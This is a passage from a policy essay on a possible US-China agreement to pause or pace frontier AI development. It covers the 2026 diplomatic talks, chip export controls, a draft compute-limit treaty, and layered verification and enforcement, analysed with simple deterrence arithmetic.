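The first argument is strong against an American company or country stopping alone. It is much weaker against a stop that China joins and inspectors can verify, though Amodei also considers stopping infeasible. The strength of the second depends on the length of the delay, because a cure that arrives two years late would still help later patients, but not those who die in the meantime. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the third. Someone who thinks the next few generations of AI will probably escape human control will not accept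 a slower version of the same plan. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he did not say what evidence would persuade it.

Rivals may also wonder whether Anthropic's June offer still stands. The company said in June that it would be good for the world to have the option of a temporary pause, but in November its chief executive wrote that he still thought "stopping or pausing" was both infeasible and undesirable. These statements can be consistent, because a company may want an option that it hopes never to use. But a competitor deciding whether to prepare for a joint pause would want to know which statement Anthropic would act on if everyone else agreed.

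## An agreement between the United States and China

An American law could slow every American developer, but it would not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba. Amodei's plan therefore ends with an attempt at an agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's. By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they had not agreed to limit what anyone builds.

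### What the two governments have agreed

The official account of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 mentioned "standard guardrails" for AI. The Next Web reported that the two governments had not agreed on the record what the guardrails would cover, and that no schedule, working group or signed text had emerged. The Council on Foreign Relations observed that a new Board of Trade seemed to leave AI, advanced chips and export controls out of the negotiations.

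Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two governments' announcements of these match almost word for word. The White House text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, while the Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI". Neither passage defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one.

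On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned there that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

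Bessent also announced an understanding that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The military understanding resembles one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. "No launch without a human" is the kind of simple rule Schelling recommended, though the word "major" weakens it. It would also be very hard to check, because a rival cannot see whether a person weighed the decision or approved a computer's suggestion without thinking. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work.

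The incident channel could help a future agreement by reducing false alarms. With the payoffs for developers A and B, a 30% chance of a false alarm meant that inspectors had to catch 77% of cheats. If A could call B to explain a suspicious event, and B believed the explanation often enough to cut the chance of a false alarm to 10%, inspectors would have to catch only 70%.

Exchanging test methods may be more useful. The United States and China could not agree on a capability threshold unless they measured capabilities the same way, and they can start comparing methods before either is willing to accept a limit.

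### Export controls and China's response

While the governments were arranging these talks, Washington was tightening its restrictions on chips. Four days before the Shenzhen meeting, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs American export controls, announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting round those controls by renting computing power abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing to a company headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

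Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced American AI chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence. Bessent said the companies were ordering few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips, and he thought China was probably many years behind. The summit left the chip disputes unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

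These controls shaped China's response to the American calls for a slowdown. In a September essay, Amodei asked for both pacing and continued limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reported that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and saying that all parties should work together. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

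Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American research organisation, asked more neutrally what cooperation on the safety of the most advanced AI would look like if the United States wants China's help while restricting its access to the computing power needed to build such AI. In November Amodei welcomed the incident channel and again called for both, urging cooperation on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

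Officially, China favours international rules. It proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi has called for a framework for governing AI that would include developing countries. The head of the Ministry of State Security has also urged faster work on a system for managing AI's security risks. But China has not offered to slow down in any of these statements.

China has its own reasons to want some limits. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, one contributor argued that Beijing fears American companies will develop powerful hacking tools, keep them from China, and leave Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure exposed. Beijing could therefore support rules on misuse and crisis communication. The contributor also thought Beijing saw AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, and would probably pursue safeguards and faster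 development together. Academics at Fudan University (2026) considered the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

### Whether a slowdown would give China the lead

Trump objects to slowing down because the United States is ahead and, he says, "whoever wins AI, wins". Bessent has described the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks. Like Amodei's argument about authoritarian states, these arguments count mainly against the United States slowing down alone.

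Even a slowdown by the United States alone might harm it less than Trump supposes. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil from, and worse models and methods to steal. In September, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation from models such as Claude and GPT. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation.

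The difference this makes depends on how much of China's progress comes from the United States. Suppose a Chinese developer is six months behind, both countries are advancing at the same speed, and the American side then slows to half speed.

| Share of Chinese progress that depends on American work | Chinese speed after the American slowdown | Time until China catches up |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 100% | 12 months |
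| **Half** | 75% | 24 months |
| **All** | 50% | Never |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The share could also change, because a follower has less to copy as it approaches the leader. China might then slow down further, or it might put more into original research. The argument works best for a short American slowdown that allows time for negotiations. A slowdown lasting several years would be riskier, because China might not remain dependent on American work.

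Export controls preserve the American lead, which gives American companies more room to slow down alone. But they also encourage China to make its own chips. That complicates an agreement, because inspectors could more easily account for chips from a few foreign suppliers than for the output of Chinese factories that the government wanted to keep secret.

Another reply is that the two governments can make an agreement without trusting each other if each can check what the other does. The United States and the Soviet Union reached such an agreement on nuclear testing after a long dispute. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that the political feasibility of AI agreements can depend on whether states can tell if the others are complying.

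### A treaty to stop at 10^24 operations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if built too soon, published a complete draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped development until it could continue safely. People could keep using existing AI systems that are not dangerous.

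The draft bans any training run above 10^24 operations and any post-training above 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 are legal if inspectors can monitor them. The 10^24 limit is a hundredth of California's threshold, and DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used more than three times that limit. The earlier example of reinforcement learning on a model with 100 billion active parameters would use about 13 times the post-training limit.

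Owners would also have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, and keep those chips in facilities that inspectors can monitor. The coalition would track new chips from the factory onwards. At the speed in earlier examples, 16 H100s would take 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and almost five years to perform 10^24. A small unregistered group of chips could therefore complete a run that should have been monitored, but would need years to reach the main limit. A hundred such groups working together could, in principle, reach it in 18 days.

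The draft deals with this partly by banning some research as well as training. It prohibits work that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, and a better way to train one model across many scattered sites could do both. Without such a ban, more efficient methods would steadily weaken the limit, as they would weaken any fixed limit on training compute.

The research ban is the hardest part to enforce, because a forbidden experiment may need only a few chips and working out a forbidden idea needs none. Governments would have to decide which computer science papers were too dangerous to publish, and researchers could reasonably fear that officials would abuse this power. But if the coalition dropped the ban, it would have to keep lowering the compute limit and monitor ever smaller groups of chips.

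The draft allows inspections of suspicious sites and provides a process for settling disputes between countries. It also permits "protective actions" against a country that endangers the agreement, even one that never joined. These range from economic penalties to sabotage and, at the extreme, military force.

The institute believed that its proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, but warned that advances in AI could weaken it. It also acknowledged that the political will did not exist, and Trump's position in Shenzhen suggests that it still does not.

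### Pacing instead of stopping

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes an international effort to control the pace of frontier AI development, as part of a broader set of policies. In Plan A, countries coordinate before any of them imposes serious rules at home. Lifland and colleagues have since suggested that it may be better to start with American regulation and then expand it. They describe four options for the United States and consider them promising, with some changes, for an international agreement too.

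The simplest agreement is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. A government could enforce this by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. Lifland and colleagues think the pause could begin almost immediately, but see it as a stopgap.

The second option lets development continue slowly. Companies might have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. To avoid arguments about what counts as safety research, companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that 25%. Publishing could work well between rival countries, since each could read the other's work instead of relying on an inspector. But it would also give each side any discoveries that made models more capable.

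A third option is a longer version of Amodei's waiting period, perhaps nine months from the end of a model's training. Under the fourth, a government might require a company to keep the existential risk from its work below 1% a month, as estimated by outside assessors. A company that stayed at 1% a month would run a risk of about 11% over a year. Lifland and colleagues regard this as the best system if officials run it well, but recognise that risk estimates are subjective. Two hostile governments would probably find this option the hardest of the four to agree on.

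The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft is easier to verify in one respect, because any large training run is a breach. Under a pacing agreement, large runs can be legal, so inspectors have to know what each one is for. But pacing would require each country to give up less, so a government that wants some of AI's benefits soon might accept Plan A and reject a complete stop.

### Verification in layers

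*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed, Miller and colleagues, 2024) groups ten proposed ways to check such agreements by how much cooperation they require. A country can use some, such as satellite images, without permission. Others require access to buildings, and a few require changes to the chips. The table shows the main layers.

| Layer | What it can reveal | Readiness | Secrets it exposes |
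|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip production and sales records** | How many chips a country should have | Usable now for new chips, slower for old or smuggled ones | Customers, sales and factory output |
| **Satellite images and power data** | Large data centres | Usable now | Very little, since inspectors stay outside |
| **On-site inspections** | How many chips there are and how they are connected | Usable once both sides allow access | Building layout, security, unrelated work |
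| **Records and monitoring hardware** | What the chips have been doing | Records exist now, but secure hardware needs years | Code, data and models, unless the system conceals them |
| **Interviews and whistleblowers** | Hidden sites, false records, banned research | Usable now, if people have protection | Anything the person knows |

Counting chips comes first because the later checks depend on it. Only a few factories can make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors there could record each chip and track it to its owner. They would also have to find the chips that companies bought before the agreement. China would have to declare any chips it had smuggled in, and might want the United States to promise not to punish it for the smuggling.

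Satellites can help to find undeclared data centres. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the 20,000 chips in the earlier example of a 10^26 run would draw about 28 megawatts, enough to require a substantial power connection and cooling equipment. But the 560 or so chips that might do the same work two years later would draw less than a megawatt, and their building could look like any other from above. The 16 chips allowed by the treaty draft would draw only about 22 kilowatts, so satellite imagery can't help enforce that limit.

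Inspectors inside a data centre can count the chips but cannot see what they are computing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early solution. (Chinchilla was a language model from Google DeepMind.) Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights held in its memory. Developers would keep a record of each training run, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would pick some chips at random, read their fingerprints, and ask the developer for the training record that explains them. They could then repeat small parts of the run to check the record.

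With random sampling, inspectors do not have to check every chip. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and uses 20,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors check 150 at random, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 20,000. The method fails if the run used unregistered chips, which is why Shavit also wanted inspectors to monitor the supply chain.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) identified six largely independent approaches to overseeing thousands of advanced chips without revealing confidential work. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The paper concluded that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI in this way, but that researchers had not yet built or thoroughly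 tested some of the technology.

Separate devices have two advantages over features inside the chip. Inspectors could add them to chips already in use, whereas chips with a new design would take years to replace the old ones. The two countries could also build the devices together, so China would not have to trust a security feature designed by an American company. They would still have to make sure nobody could tamper with the devices or use them to steal models.

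People can reveal things that equipment misses, such as a second set of records or a laboratory under another name. The chance that somebody talks rises with the number of people who know. If each person on a secret project has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in any month, the chance of exposure within a year is 91% for a team of 200 but only 45% for a team of 50. As AI agents take over more research, a secret project will need fewer people, and this layer of verification will weaken.

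Whistleblowers would also be less likely to come forward in China, where exposing a state project could be extremely dangerous. American officials might therefore doubt that they would hear about Chinese cheating, while expecting American journalists and courts to expose any American cheating. Chinese officials might worry about classified American projects that no journalist has heard of. Both governments would have to protect informants, perhaps by letting them leave the country with their families.

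### How quickly inspectors would have to find a hidden project

A secret project matters less if inspectors find it before it can succeed. Given the payoffs for A and B, inspectors must catch at least two thirds of cheats to deter cheating. The table shows the monthly chance of discovery this would require, assuming the chance stays constant throughout the project.

| Length of the secret project | Monthly chance of discovery needed |
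|---|---|
| **3 months** | 31% |
| **6 months** | 17% |
| **12 months** | 9% |
| **24 months** | 4.5% |

Better training methods therefore make cheating harder to deter, because they shorten the project as well as reduce the number of chips it needs. Deterrence is easier when both sides fear the technology. If both thought a race carried a 25% chance of disaster, catching a third of cheats would be enough, and the monthly chance of detection needed for a six-month project would fall from 17% to about 6.5%.

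No single layer has to reach these levels. Suppose that over the life of a project, chip records have a 40% chance of exposing it, satellites 30% and whistleblowers 30%. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 71%, just enough to deter cheating. But they might not be independent, because a security service that could secretly make its own chips might also be good at disguising buildings and silencing staff.

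### What happens after a breach

If inspectors find a forbidden project, no court can force the United States or China to close it, and both countries can veto action by the United Nations Security Council. If one country broke the agreement, the other would have to punish it directly or resume its own development.

The United States can punish cheating by restricting chip exports, and China can do so by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for many electronic products. The Next Web reported in May that China's rare earth exports were still about 50% below their level before it restricted them. The threat of these restrictions could work like the fines for companies, reducing the share of cheats that inspectors have to catch.

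But if China cannot buy the best American chips whether or not it complies, it has less to lose by cheating. The United States could give China more reason to comply by offering to relax its export controls during compliance and threatening to restore them after a breach. That would conflict with Amodei's proposal to maintain the controls, and the additional chips would help China if it later left the agreement.

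A harsher form of enforcement would be to disable the forbidden project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue, much as Katzke and Futerman did, that even without a treaty, states have reason to attack a rival's project if it seems close to giving that rival dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The attacker might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, and could go as far as bombing data centres. If all states expected such attacks, none would have much to gain by racing for dominance.

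Such a threat would strengthen deterrence if it worked. Suppose that when B catches A racing in secret, B disables A's project, leaving A with 0 instead of 4. Cheating is then worse for A than honesty if inspectors catch more than 40% of cheats. Without the threat, they would have to catch more than two thirds.

But sabotage would make false alarms much more dangerous. An honest A that B wrongly accuses would get 0 instead of the 4 it gets from a race without sabotage. A's expected payoff from honesty is then 6(1 − *f*), where *f* is the chance of a false alarm. If *f* is more than one third, this is less than the 4 A would get from an open race without an agreement. These payoffs also leave out the possibility that A treats the sabotage as an act of war.

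Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, doubt that this doctrine is comparable to nuclear deterrence. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under this doctrine a state would strike first, against a project that has not yet harmed it. The target could also move or copy its models, so even a successful attack might delay it only briefly. If B thinks that attacking A would probably start a war, A may not believe B's threat.

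Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that states would struggle to know when to attack. They would have to use signs such as a rival's chips and data centres to judge how close it was to superintelligence, and could miss an advance in methods that required few of either. They could also mistake ordinary work for a bid for dominance and attack needlessly. A treaty with inspectors would reduce both errors. Hendrycks and colleagues' threat might then work as a last resort, though the two governments would first have to agree on what counts as a breach.
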